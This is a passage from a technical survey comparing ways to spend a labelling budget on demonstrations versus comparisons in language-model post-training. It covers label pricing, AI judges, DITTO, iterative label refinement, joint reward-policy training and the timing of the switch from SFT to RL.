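The good range can also lie away from the middle. For Llama models on helpfulness, an even split came within 5 per cent of the best score in only 20 per cent of cases. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest finding the range with the smallest model in the same family. A team would train this model at the full budget once for each of five SFT shares, from 0 to 100 per cent, and use the midpoint of the shares that do well. In tests on models with up to 8 billion parameters, this choice came within 5 per cent of the larger model's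 best score 94.3 per cent of the time.

The computing costs only about $2.10 for five runs with 10,000 labels each, but the labels are a much larger expense. A team needs $B$ demonstrations to test a 100 per cent share of demonstrations and $B$ comparisons to test a share of zero, so it would have to buy $2B$ labels to learn how to divide $B$ of them. Leaving out these two extremes still requires $1.5B$ labels. The method makes sense for a team that already has labels for a similar task or can buy synthetic ones for the trial, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether the best share for synthetic labels is also the best for human ones.

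Their results also make the figure of 1,000 look less precise. At budgets below 5,000 labels, scores were noisy and the ranking of the shares changed from one budget to the next. The researchers excluded these budgets from their main analysis. SFT may have a real advantage at very small budgets, but it is unlikely to end at exactly 1,000 labels.

### Why 1,000 here and 5,000 to 10,000 in 2021

In the book-summary experiment, comparisons became the better choice per label somewhere between 5,000 and 10,000 demonstrations. That range counts only demonstrations, while the newer figure of 1,000 from Raghavendra and colleagues is the total number of labels, so the two are not directly comparable. When all labels are counted, the two approaches in the book experiment tied at 10,000 and the mixed set did better at 20,000.

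The newer paper's conclusion is also less definite than its headline figure. It recommends SFT followed by comparisons for budgets above 10,000, which leaves a wide transition between 1,000 and 10,000. The two studies are much closer than they first appear when measured in total labels.

A team with a budget of 800 labels should probably never switch to comparisons. For larger budgets, the point at which to stop collecting demonstrations depends on the total, so a total of 1,000 does not mean that a team should stop after 1,000 demonstrations.

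Differences in design probably explain much of the remaining gap. The book experiment used equal numbers of demonstrations and comparisons and no mixed set smaller than 10,000, so it could not have found an earlier crossover. Its GPT-3-era model also had more to learn from demonstrations than Llama 3.1 or Qwen2.5 did.

Book labellers also compared summaries from the policy they were training, while the newer study used stored pairs, many of them written by other models. If the preferred response is better than anything the policy would write, the pair partly serves as a demonstration, even though its price covers only the judgement. This would make comparisons look more effective and the crossover come earlier.

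The summarisation task has another bias in the same direction, because it used the same Reddit summaries of uneven quality and the same careful comparisons as the 2020 study. The helpfulness task is fairer because both kinds of label come from the same rated answers.

Using stored pairs can also make comparisons look worse than they are. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) warns that such pairs may miss mistakes that appear only in the model's own outputs. In experiments by Swamy and colleagues, online training beat DPO trained on a fixed set of pairs, so RL with fresh samples might get more from the same labels. But RL would also need enough comparisons to train a useful reward model. The figure of 1,000 therefore applies to methods like DPO and KTO, and could be higher or lower for RL.

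GPT-4o wrote the mathematics solutions, scored the pairs and judged the summaries and helpful answers, so some of the measured improvement could reflect what GPT-4o scores highly rather than what people prefer. This matters least in mathematics and instruction following, where the final tests have checkable answers.

The results are harder to apply to a general assistant, because each model learned only one skill. An assistant with 20 skills would need 20,000 demonstrations if each skill required its own 1,000, but it could need far fewer if learning one skill helped with others. Wang and colleagues also trained for one task at a time, and they caution that results are less predictable when a model is trained on general data and then applied to a specific task.

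### How prices change the best division

So far, every label has cost the same. Suppose instead that a demonstration costs 2 units, a comparison costs 1, and a team has 10,000 units. After buying 1,000 demonstrations, the team can spend the remaining 8,000 units on either 4,000 more demonstrations or 8,000 comparisons.

The table shows how this choice changes with the price ratio. The cheaper label always costs 1 unit, and the budget is always 10,000 units.

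| Price of a demonstration to a comparison | Demonstrations only | 1,000 demonstrations, then comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 1,000 | 1,000 and none |
| 5:1 | 2,000 | 1,000 and 5,000 |
| 2:1 | 5,000 | 1,000 and 8,000 |
| 1:1 | 10,000 | 1,000 and 9,000 |
| 1:5 | 10,000 | 1,000 and 1,800 |

With a budget of 10,000 units, if a demonstration costs 10 units and a comparison costs 1, then 1,000 demonstrations use up the whole budget, and a team that wants any comparisons has to collect fewer. If a demonstration costs 1 unit and a comparison costs 5, a team that stops after 1,000 demonstrations gives up another 9,000 for only 1,800 comparisons.

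Raghavendra and colleagues simulated these five ratios for mathematics and instruction following. Under most of them, spending more on comparisons after some initial SFT was better. Heavy spending on demonstrations made sense only for small budgets, or when demonstrations were much cheaper than comparisons.

The simulation rescaled the costs of the existing runs without changing the labels, so a demonstration that cost ten times as much was no better. In practice, a team that pays more usually expects a more skilled writer, so the simulation may undervalue expensive demonstrations.

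For the researchers' synthetic labels, a demonstration cost about twice as much as a comparison. They describe the ratio for human labels as between 2:1 and 1:1, but the prices they cite give a range from 0.75:1 to 1.5:1, so a human comparison could cost more than a demonstration.

Prices also create two meanings of "share". If demonstrations make up a share $s$ of the labels and each costs $\rho$ times as much as a comparison, their share of the money is

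$$\frac{\rho s}{\rho s+1-s}$$

The main results of the 2025 study are based on each type's share of the labels, whereas the price experiments by Wang and colleagues are based on its share of the money. If a quarter of the labels are demonstrations, they take 40 per cent of the money when a demonstration costs twice as much as a comparison, and 77 per cent when it costs ten times as much. A team that mistakes a share of the labels for a share of the money could therefore buy far too few demonstrations.

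Wang and colleagues varied the cost of a demonstration from one to ten times that of a comparison and found that the exact division of the budget generally mattered less as demonstrations became more expensive. The division mattered more when they budgeted by computing time, because DPO takes two to three times as long per example as SFT. For the smallest Llama model in mathematics, only one of the shares they tested came within 10 per cent of the best score. Teams whose comparisons cost more than their demonstrations therefore have more reason to test the division carefully.

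*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives limited statistical support for buying both labels and comparisons. It studies how to estimate a quantity, such as the relationship between hedging and politeness in online requests, from a mixture of true labels and comparisons between two AI guesses. Without enough true labels, the estimate does not converge to the right value, however large the dataset. Comparisons are worth buying only if they add enough information for their cost. The theory does not cover language model training, where a demonstration is one of many good answers rather than a true value.

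Expert labels are harder to price because leading developers rarely disclose what they pay. But if the same experts write the demonstrations and make the comparisons, the relative cost depends only on how long each takes. Based on WebGPT's labelling times, a demonstration costs 1.5 times as much as a comparison. At an illustrative $100 an hour, a demonstration would cost $25 and a comparison about $17. The hourly rate does matter when a team considers replacing the experts with a model.

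### AI judges

An AI judge can make a comparison for a fraction of a cent, but its choices don't always match people's. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used people to correct only the most doubtful choices. GPT-4o first labelled every pair, and the researchers trained a reward model on those labels. They then ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model agreed with GPT-4o's choice. Pairs near the bottom were the most likely to be mislabelled, so people relabelled many of them. The researchers trained the next reward model on the corrected pairs and those with strong agreement, then repeated the process.

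On a dataset of assistant conversations, GPT-4o matched the human choices 74.7 per cent of the time. With human labels for 6 per cent of the pairs, the reward model reached 89.6 per cent. On Reddit summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8 to 88.0 per cent with human labels for 7 per cent of the pairs.

The researchers also trained policies with DPO and asked another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to compare their answers with those of the SFT model.

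| Source of the comparison labels | Win rate on conversations | Win rate on Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random human corrections | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with targeted human corrections | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

On conversations, comparisons labelled only by GPT-4o brought no improvement over SFT, so switching to these cheap labels would not have helped. On summaries, they worked nearly as well as human labels. Xu and colleagues suggest that their method beat the fully human-labelled set because it filtered out noisy labels.

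Using AI to label comparisons could justify an earlier switch, mainly when people still have to write the demonstrations. If a human comparison costs $0.67 and an AI comparison $0.0011, having AI label every pair and people relabel 6 per cent costs about $0.04 per pair. A human demonstration at $0.50 to $1.00 would then cost 12 to 24 times as much as a comparison. That ratio is above the highest in the 2025 simulations and favours an early switch. The saving may be smaller than this, because people check the hardest pairs and may need longer for them. If a model can also write acceptable demonstrations, the ratio returns to about 2:1.

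Other datasets seem to need more human work. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a system that predicts which pairs will benefit most from a human label. On a dataset of more than 10,000 pairs, human labels for about 37 per cent were enough to beat a fully human-labelled set, measured by the reward model's score on a benchmark, not the quality of a trained policy. At the same prices, each pair would cost about $0.25, so a human demonstration would cost two to four times as much as a pair. Human labels helped most on requests with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex requirements.

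Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost in *Human or Synthetic?*. They estimated that a human example cost $1.30, based on an earlier project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 and released about 45,000 examples. A synthetic example cost one to two cents, including the conversation and both answers. For each budget, they ran SFT on the preferred answers and then DPO on the pairs.

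Synthetic data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars of spending, and further spending added little. On helpfulness, human data did better than synthetic data for two of the three models, but only at $13,000. On summarisation, human data was still worse at that price. A language model judged the results, though it agreed with two human judges about as often as the two agreed with each other.

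Banerjee and colleagues found that combining separate sets of human and synthetic examples did not help. This seems to conflict with the results of Xu and colleagues, but they used human labels to correct particular mistakes in a synthetic set. A small amount of human work may be more valuable as a check on AI comparisons than as additional data.

The same study shows that training on a small budget of labels can make a model worse. Qwen2.5 began with a 41 per cent win rate on Reddit summaries. After training on 769 human examples, which would cost about $1,000, its win rate fell to 28 per cent, and it took about 6,000 examples to recover. Wang and colleagues saw a similar dip when they trained Qwen models on demonstrations alone for this task. The advice to spend a small budget on demonstrations therefore depends on the model having something to learn from them. If the model can already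 do the task fairly well, a few hundred labels of either kind may make it worse.

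## Experiments where moving on to comparisons was not the best use of labels

Budget experiments usually use demonstrations only for SFT and comparisons only for the preference fine-tuning that follows. But a developer can also turn demonstrations into comparisons, use comparisons to repair demonstrations, or train on both at once. Each option changes how much the next label helps, and in some experiments these options beat the usual sequence.

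### Comparisons made from demonstrations

*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam, Hejna and colleagues) introduces DITTO, a method for a single user who wants a model to write the way they do. Such a user will not label thousands of pairs, so DITTO uses fewer than ten demonstrations and treats each one as preferable to anything the model writes.

Training starts with a short round of SFT on the demonstrations. The model then writes several responses to each prompt, and the algorithm pairs them with the user's demonstration, which always counts as the preferred response. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the updated model writes new responses for the next round. If $D_E$ is the set of demonstrations and $D_t$ is the set of responses from round $t$, the assumed ranking is

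$$D_E \succeq D_t \succeq D_{t-1} \succeq \dots \succeq D_0$$

In each batch, 70 per cent of the pairs contain a demonstration and a response from the current model, 20 per cent contain a demonstration and a response from an older version of the model, and 10 per cent contain responses from a later and an earlier version. With ten responses per prompt, four demonstrations yield 40 pairs a round. These pairs are used for preference fine-tuning without anyone judging them, so no comparisons are collected.

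It is not obvious that this should help, because Swamy and colleagues proved that a simple linear version of the same idea gives the same average update as SFT. DITTO differs from that version because it uses DPO's nonlinear loss and keeps older responses. Fresh responses also seem to matter, since DITTO's win rate on emails and blog posts fell from 70.1 to 57.3 per cent when the model wrote all its responses at the start. Removing only the pairs that used older responses lowered the win rate from 70.1 to 63.6 per cent.

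Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on 16 people, many of them PhD students familiar with prompting. Everyone chose four email-writing tasks and supplied two demonstrations each for two of them, with the option of editing a GPT-4 draft. The participants then judged emails for the other two tasks without knowing which method had produced them.

| Method | Match-ups won |
|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% |
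| SFT on the demonstrations | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the demonstrations in its prompt | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt written by the participant | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with only the task | 27.3% |

These percentages cover match-ups against all the other methods. Each method had 128 match-ups; DITTO won 88 and SFT won 71. Only 32 match-ups set DITTO directly against SFT. DITTO's lead was statistically significant, and a larger test with GPT-4 as the judge also supports it. In that test, DITTO learned from seven texts by each of 20 authors, and its win rate was on average 11.7 percentage points higher than SFT's.

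The case against collecting comparisons rests on much less evidence. One of the DITTO researchers wrote four demonstrations and labelled 500 pairs of responses from Mistral 7B, the model that DITTO started from. DPO on these pairs did not bring the model any closer to DITTO's results. Pairs from a model that had already had SFT on the demonstrations helped more, but 500 were still too few to match DITTO. If each comparison took 30 seconds, labelling 500 would take more than four hours.

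One person, who also helped develop the method, did the labelling, and each test used only 20 pairs of outputs. With so few pairs, two equally good models could easily produce a result of 12 to 8. The figure of "more than 500" comparisons is a lower bound set by where the experiment stopped, so the number needed could be 600 or 6,000.

Poor coverage is a plausible explanation for the result. If the model writes only generic emails, choosing the better of two reveals little about how a particular person writes, while a demonstration includes wording the model would rarely produce. Demonstrations should have less of an advantage when the model's responses already vary in the desired quality, such as accuracy.

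Extra demonstrations also soon lost value. Compared with a single demonstration, three improved the win rate by 11.9 per cent and seven by 15.4 per cent. For this kind of task, a team can have no good reason to ask the user for comparisons even when another demonstration would add little.

DITTO also depended on starting with a model that had already learned to follow instructions, in this case Mistral 7B. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that a handful of demonstrations cannot teach both instruction-following and a personal style. When they ran SFT on a version of Mistral with only pretraining, it won 10.4 per cent of match-ups against DITTO. Training on a personal style could also damage other abilities, and some models refused to write programs. Switching off the small set of added parameters for such requests solved this problem.

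Assuming that demonstrations are always better is reasonable when people are showing their own taste, but riskier when there is a right answer the demonstrator may not know, or when the demonstrator performs badly, as in the Atari game Breakout.

### When both kinds of label are unreliable

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) studies what happens when the people who write demonstrations and compare responses make many mistakes in both tasks. The researchers mostly simulated these people with small models. They trained a small model on correct answers to half of the problems, then used it to write demonstrations for the other half. A classifier built from the same small model supplied the comparisons. They then trained a larger model on these labels and measured its performance against correct or reference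 answers.

| Task | Supervising model | Model in training |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 2 billion parameters | 7 billion |
| School mathematics | 7 billion | 70 billion |
| Database queries in SQL | 2 billion | 70 billion |
| Following instructions and refusing unsafe ones | 2 billion | 7 billion |

In all four settings, SFT on the flawed demonstrations produced a model better than its supervisor, though much worse than one trained on correct demonstrations. DPO then improved the model little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse.

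In school mathematics, DPO did improve on SFT when the researchers kept the flawed demonstrations but made the comparisons perfect by checking responses against the known answers. Flawed demonstrations alone were therefore not enough to make DPO fail. DPO also improved on SFT when the researchers first removed the incorrect demonstrations.

Unreliable comparisons cause the failure through the drift penalty. Under the formula for the best policy, if one response's reward is higher than another's by $\Delta$, training multiplies the odds of the first against the second by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose flawed demonstrations have left a model right only 10 per cent of the time on one type of problem, and the supervisor picks the right answer in 80 per cent of comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, that 80 per cent corresponds to a reward lead of $\ln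 4\approx1.4$ for the right answer. Training then makes the model right almost every time if $\beta=0.1$, but only 15 per cent of the time if $\beta=3$.

A small $\beta$ therefore looks better until the supervisor gets something consistently wrong. Suppose that on another type of problem the model starts out right 90 per cent of the time, but the supervisor prefers the wrong answer in 80 per cent of comparisons. The model ends up wrong almost every time with $\beta=0.1$, but is still right 85 per cent of the time with $\beta=3$. A large $\beta$ protects the model from the supervisor's mistakes, but it also stops the model from unlearning the mistakes in the demonstrations.

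These numbers are illustrative, but the experiments followed the same pattern. Weaker penalties consistently worked better when comparisons were perfect. With unreliable comparisons, weak penalties led to overoptimization, and only a narrow range of strong penalties improved results at all.

The example depends on systematic errors, because random errors would shrink the reward lead without reversing it. This may explain why comparisons held up better when Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who made random errors. A small model, by contrast, tends to misunderstand the same kinds of problem repeatedly. Ye and colleagues also tried three alternative losses designed for noisy preferences. After four rounds in school mathematics, these losses reached between 33.9 and 35.3 per cent, compared with 34.1 per cent for ordinary DPO.

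### Using comparisons to repair demonstrations

Ye and colleagues proposed another use for the comparisons, which they call iterative label refinement. Instead of training the model to prefer one response to another, it uses each choice to decide whether to replace a demonstration. One round works as follows:

1. Split the demonstrations in half and train a separate SFT model on each half.
2. Have each model answer the prompts from the half it did not train on, so that it cannot simply repeat a mistake it has memorised.
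3. Ask the supervisor to compare each new response with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace demonstrations that lose, up to 15 per cent of the dataset, starting with the most confident choices.
5. Train a new model on the revised dataset, starting again from the pretrained model.

Restarting training lets the model change a lot without optimizing for errors in a learned reward. The table shows accuracy in school mathematics with a 2-billion-parameter supervisor.

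| Use of the comparisons | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs of model responses | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DPO on pairs of a demonstration and a model response | 36.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
| Label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

The second row uses the same kind of pair as label refinement, but accuracy still falls. So the benefit of label refinement seems to come from how training uses the choices, not from asking the supervisor a better question.

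Refinement also beat DPO on SQL queries and instruction following. In mathematics, it brought larger gains when the 7-billion-parameter model supervised the 70-billion-parameter one. The supervisor's comparisons were unreliable but still necessary, because performance fell in all four settings when the researchers replaced demonstrations without them.

How reliable do the comparisons have to be? Consider only the pairs in which one response is right and the other wrong. Let $a$ be the share in which the existing demonstration is right, and $q$ the share in which the supervisor chooses correctly. If the supervisor is equally reliable in both cases, a round fixes a share $(1-a)q$ and spoils a share $a(1-q)$. The dataset improves if

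$$(1-a)q > a(1-q),\quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad q>a$$

Ye and colleagues say that the supervisor only has to be right more than half the time, but that is enough only while $a$, the share of these pairs in which the demonstration is right, is at most half. As the dataset improves, $a$ is likely to rise, so a supervisor who was accurate enough in the first round may not be by the fifth. Choosing only the most confident replacements reduces this problem.

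The researchers then repeated the test with human labelers. Online workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and 30 to 60 seconds to make each comparison. DPO and label refinement each received 1,000 comparisons per round for two rounds. The researchers trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on these labels and used GPT-4o to judge its answers.

Some demonstrations were wrong. When asked to explain a random forest, a machine-learning method, one worker described an unmapped forest. Another worker later chose the model's correct explanation instead. In both rounds, for more than 20 per cent of prompts, workers were at least moderately confident that the model's response was better.

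Label refinement improved the model steadily. DPO with a weak penalty improved it quickly and then levelled off, while DPO with a strong penalty improved it slowly. Comparisons made by people were therefore more useful to DPO than comparisons made by the small models. Ye and colleagues note that the results most resembled their simulations with flawed demonstrations and reliable comparisons, probably because judging everyday answers is fairly easy even in a hurry. The test of the penalties was imperfect because the workers had compared responses from models trained only at $\beta=0.1$.

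These results are not evidence for going back to writing demonstrations. The team still spent its next hour of labelling on comparisons and did not test whether the workers could have written better demonstrations in that time. At the workers' pace, 1,000 comparisons took 8 to 17 hours, in which they could have written roughly 500 demonstrations. The study also tested only DPO and related losses, so a separate reward model with RL might do better or worse.

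Mathematics and SQL made the experiments easy to score, but a developer who can check answers automatically may not need human comparisons. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on RL for language models, developers often skip preference fine-tuning for such tasks and go straight from an instruction-trained model to RL with a verifiable reward. Label refinement is more relevant when answers are hard to check and the labellers are often wrong.

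### Training on both kinds of data at once

In the usual sequence, the reward model learns only from comparisons, although demonstrations also show what people want. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, argue that this wastes information, especially when comparisons are scarce. Their method, called AIHF, fits one reward model to both datasets:

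$$\max_\phi\ w\,L_1(\pi_\phi)+L_2(r_\phi)\quad\text{where}\quad \pi_\phi=\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_\phi]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_0]$$

$L_1$ is the average log-probability that the policy gives to the demonstrations, and $L_2$ is the average log-probability that the reward model gives to the labellers' choices. The weight $w$ controls how much the demonstrations count, and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. The second expression requires the policy to be the best one for the current reward. If $w=0$, the reward model learns only from comparisons, as in ordinary RL on a learned reward.

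In practice, training alternates between the policy and the reward model. RL first improves the policy on the current reward. The reward model then learns to score preferred responses above rejected ones, and demonstrations above the policy's new responses, much as DITTO ranks them.

A small example from the paper shows why this could help. Two responses are equally good. Each appears 50 times in 100 demonstrations, but the first happens to win six of 10 comparisons. With $\beta=1$, the usual sequence gives the first response a probability of 60 per cent, because it applies the reward from the 10 comparisons in full. AIHF effectively pools the 110 labels and gives it $56/110$, or 51 per cent. Both probabilities are the same if 10 demonstrations split six to four and 100 comparisons split evenly.

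A team could avoid part of this problem without joint training by strengthening the drift penalty when comparisons are scarce. With $\beta=5$, the first response would get 52 per cent. But no penalty helps when demonstrations are scarce, because the comparisons correctly show no difference in reward and the usual sequence leaves the SFT model's 60 per cent unchanged.

Pooling is also risky because it treats every demonstration as evidence of good quality. In the Reddit project, the uneven summaries would have outnumbered the careful comparisons by almost two to one. Giving the demonstrations less weight would reduce their influence, but the team would first have to recognise that the summaries were poor.

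Li and colleagues tested the method on assistant conversations with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and 10,000 demonstrations. A separate reward model scored the results (higher is better).

| Method | With 5,000 comparisons | With 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| RL on a reward learned from comparisons | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| AIHF | 1.17 | 1.19 |

AIHF with 5,000 comparisons beat ordinary RL with 10,000. Going from 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons raised the score by 0.19 with ordinary RL but by only 0.02 with AIHF, which is less than the variation between runs. So a team might have good reason to collect more than 5,000 comparisons if it uses ordinary RL, but not if it uses AIHF. *Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment* (2025), the published version of the paper, also reports especially large gains when the amounts of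 demonstration and comparison data are unbalanced.

The data may have made the method look better than it is. The "demonstrations" were the preferred responses from a comparison dataset. A language model wrote them, and the same pool of labellers chose them and made the comparisons, so both kinds of label reflected the same taste. If one group writes demonstrations and another group with different standards compares responses, a single reward may fit neither group well.

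The advantage was smaller on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with about 208,000 demonstrations and 61,000 comparisons. Averaged over six benchmarks, the SFT model scored 59.5 per cent, DPO 63.2 and AIHF 64.8. AIHF also sampled new responses during training, which could account for some of its lead over DPO, but a simpler version that added the SFT loss to DPO without new samples reached 64.3. These benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so the scores are weak evidence of whether people would prefer the answers.

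The reward model's improvement was similarly narrow. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks responses correctly, adding demonstrations raised accuracy on reasoning from 69.2 to 76.8 per cent. Accuracy hardly changed on safety and fell slightly on both conversation tests.

The researchers also ran experiments on simulated robots, with 10,000 samples of expert behaviour and 20,000 comparisons between poor and mediocre behaviour. RL with a reward model trained on the comparisons failed to improve a policy that had first imitated the expert, while AIHF did well starting from a random policy. The comparisons covered only behaviour worse than what the imitation policy had already learned, so they gave little evidence about how to improve it.

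Later work supports combining the stages, but mostly with a different kind of reward. *SRFT* (2025) adds the SFT and RL losses together to train models to reason. In a preliminary experiment, this training was more efficient than SFT followed by RL. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) learns a reward from demonstrations instead of explicit human preferences. Jiang and colleagues review several studies in which joint objectives beat SFT or RL alone, but report that SFT followed by RL remains common practice when a reliable reward model is available, and typically gives the best published results. Joint training can also need considerably more computing, so it may not be cheaper even if it needs fewer labels.

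### When to trust the demonstrations

DITTO and AIHF train the model to favour a demonstration over its own response, whereas label refinement lets a supervisor discard the demonstration. The choice between these methods should depend on how often the demonstration is better than the model's response.

When a user writes a few emails to show their own style, those emails are almost by definition better than the model's, because the user is the final judge of that style and a general model is unlikely to match it by chance. But when hurried workers answer difficult questions, the model may already answer better than they do, as it did in Ye and colleagues' simulations. Ranking every demonstration above the model's responses would then teach the model to prefer many wrong answers.

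All of these methods also reuse demonstrations after the first round of SFT, unlike most budget experiments. Reuse could move the crossover at about 1,000 labels in either direction. A demonstration is more useful if it also trains the reward model, which favours collecting more of them. But a team can also get more out of the demonstrations it already has, so it may be able to stop collecting sooner. None of these teams divided a fixed budget of time or money between the two kinds of label, so we can't tell from their results which effect is larger.

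Before ordering a large batch of comparisons, a team can check its demonstrations cheaply. It could hold back 200 demonstrations from SFT and ask labellers to compare each with the model's response to the same prompt, without telling them which is which. If the demonstrations nearly always win, the team can create similar pairs automatically, and more demonstrations may still be worth buying. If the model often wins, paying the same writers for more demonstrations is a poor use of money, and the team can use the comparisons to identify which demonstrations to replace. This test only works if the labellers are competent judges, so the team should include some prompts with known answers to measure how often they choose correctly.

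## Experiments on how long to train on demonstrations before reinforcement learning

After collecting demonstrations, a team still has to decide how long to train on them. Since 2025, many researchers have studied this by saving copies of a model (checkpoints) at several points during SFT, running the same RL from each one, and comparing the final models. Most of these studies use verifiable rewards and demonstrations written by other language models. Because the checkpoints in a run share one set of demonstrations, the results show when to switch from SFT to RL, but not whether to collect demonstrations or comparisons next.

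Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, split the final score into two parts:

$$P_{\text{final}}(x)=P_{\text{SFT}}(x)+G(x)$$

Here $x$ is the amount of SFT, $P_{\text{SFT}}(x)$ is the model's score when SFT stops, and $G(x)$ is the improvement that RL then adds. More SFT usually raises $P_{\text{SFT}}$ and lowers $G$, so SFT is worth continuing only while $P_{\text{SFT}}$ rises faster than $G$ falls. Researchers call a model's capacity to improve under further training its plasticity.

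### Results that favour a late switch

Ding and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. During RL, the Qwen model earned a reward for each correct final answer. They tracked validation loss, the SFT loss on solutions held out of training, and called SFT stable while this loss stayed within 2 per cent of its lowest value. They counted a later rise of up to 10 per cent as mild overfitting and a larger rise as severe.

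They recommend switching in the stable part. To compare checkpoints, they fitted a curve to each RL run and estimated the ceiling that the score would approach with unlimited RL. The table shows some results for their largest dataset of 889,000 solutions.

| SFT steps | Score before RL | Estimated ceiling after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 360 | 69.2 | 82.5 |
| 720 | 71.9 | 80.7 |
| 1,800 | 74.1 | 81.0 |
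| 7,200 | 77.3 | 84.0 |
| 10,800 | 77.7 | 83.1 |
| 14,080 | 76.2 | 84.0 |

These figures support a late switch, but less firmly than the comparison the researchers emphasise, between 80.7 at 720 steps and 84.0 at 7,200. The checkpoint at 360 steps used a twentieth of the SFT compute, yet its ceiling was only 1.5 points below the best. The fitted curves also typically missed later measurements by about 0.9 points, so the differences among the last three rows mean little.

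A smaller test on Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters measured scores directly after 200 steps of RL. Without SFT, RL raised the model's score from 59.8 to 74.5. After 172 steps of SFT, RL raised it from 75.7 to 78.8, and after 1,720 steps, in the stable part, from 78.6 to 79.8. The last nine-tenths of SFT therefore added one point to the final score. The test included no checkpoint past the stable part, so it cannot show when more SFT would become harmful.

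Switching late also helped on subjects outside the training data. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, RL reached 51.0 from the 7-billion-parameter checkpoint at 360 steps and 57.0 from the one at 10,800 steps. Nearly all of that improvement came from SFT.

Long SFT outperformed methods that merge SFT and RL, such as SRFT. It scored 76.9 alone, and RL then raised the score to 78.1. The highest estimated ceiling for RL alone or for a merged method was 74.3. Ding and colleagues argue that merged methods looked better in earlier work because researchers compared them with SFT on only about 46,000 examples.

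*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, by Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), also found that switching too early wastes the RL stage. They invented biographies, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to memorize some of the facts and supplied others in the prompt. SFT covered questions answerable from memory alone or from the prompt alone, and RL then used questions that needed both. One question was about the occupation of the business partner of a newspaper's new chief editor. The prompt names the editor, but the partner's identity has to come from the model's memory.

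The researchers started RL from four SFT checkpoints. RL gave poor results after 1,000 steps of SFT, when the training loss was about 0.44. It worked far better after 2,000 steps, when the loss was about 0.16, although the score before RL had risen only moderately. Results peaked at about 3,000 steps. By 4,000 steps the loss was about 0.0004, so the model had almost memorised its training data, but RL still worked about as well as it had from the 3,000-step checkpoint.

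### Results that favour an early switch

In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model learned to navigate a simulated app by clicking icons. SFT taught it what individual icons do and some complete routes between screens. RL then rewarded single clicks for the right action, position, icon and format. The researchers compared starting RL after one, two, three, four and five passes through the SFT data. The model with one pass began RL with a lower reward, but its reward rose faster and levelled off highest. These rewards come from the RL training tasks, so they don't show which model would do best on unfamiliar screens.

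Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, compared more extreme amounts of SFT. They trained EvoLM, a 4-billion-parameter model, for either 2 or 32 passes on mathematics data, then ran the same RL on both versions. The scores below average its results in mathematics with those on three tests of science and general knowledge. In the last row, the researchers applied a repair to the over-trained model before RL.

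| Starting model | Before RL | After RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes of SFT | 9.1 | 17.0 | 7.9 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 | 4.9 |
| 32 passes, then the repair | 5.4 | 17.5 | 12.1 |

The over-trained model started higher but finished lower. The main comparison tested only two durations, so the best time to switch could have been after one pass or after ten.

The harm was less consistent when the team trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to act as a customer-service agent. Over-training lowered the model's success rate after RL from 78.3 to 70.3 per cent on retail requests, but raised it from 16.1 to 19.9 per cent on airline requests.

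### What over-training does to a model

One explanation is that the model becomes overconfident. The average entropy, or uncertainty, of EvoLM's next-token predictions fell from 0.184 after 2 passes to 0.024 after 32, when the model usually gave almost all the probability to one token. Its answers also became less varied, so extra attempts helped less. On a standard mathematics test, the share of problems it solved at least once in several attempts was 15.3 percentage points higher than its single-attempt score after 2 passes, and 11.2 points higher after 32.

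A lack of variety in a model's answers can leave RL with little to learn from. GRPO, the RL method in that study, learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong. With eight answers to each prompt, a model that solves a problem half the time produces a mixed group more than 99 per cent of the time. A model that succeeds 99 per cent of the time produces one only about 8 per cent of the time. The same is true of a model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time, even though it still has almost everything to learn.

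Uninformative groups cannot be the whole explanation, because they should produce small gradients (the calculated direction and size of each change to the parameters). Liu and colleagues found that the over-trained model had much larger gradients than the model with 2 passes, even though its parameters moved less during RL. Successive gradients may have pointed in conflicting directions and largely cancelled out, but the experiment does not establish this.

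Over-training also moved some parameters very far from their pretrained values. RL makes much smaller changes than SFT, so it is unlikely to undo such shifts. The repair, called Rejuvenation, reverses some of them directly. It first averages the over-trained model with the pretrained one:

$$\theta_{\text{fused}}=\alpha\,\theta_{\text{over}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{base}}$$

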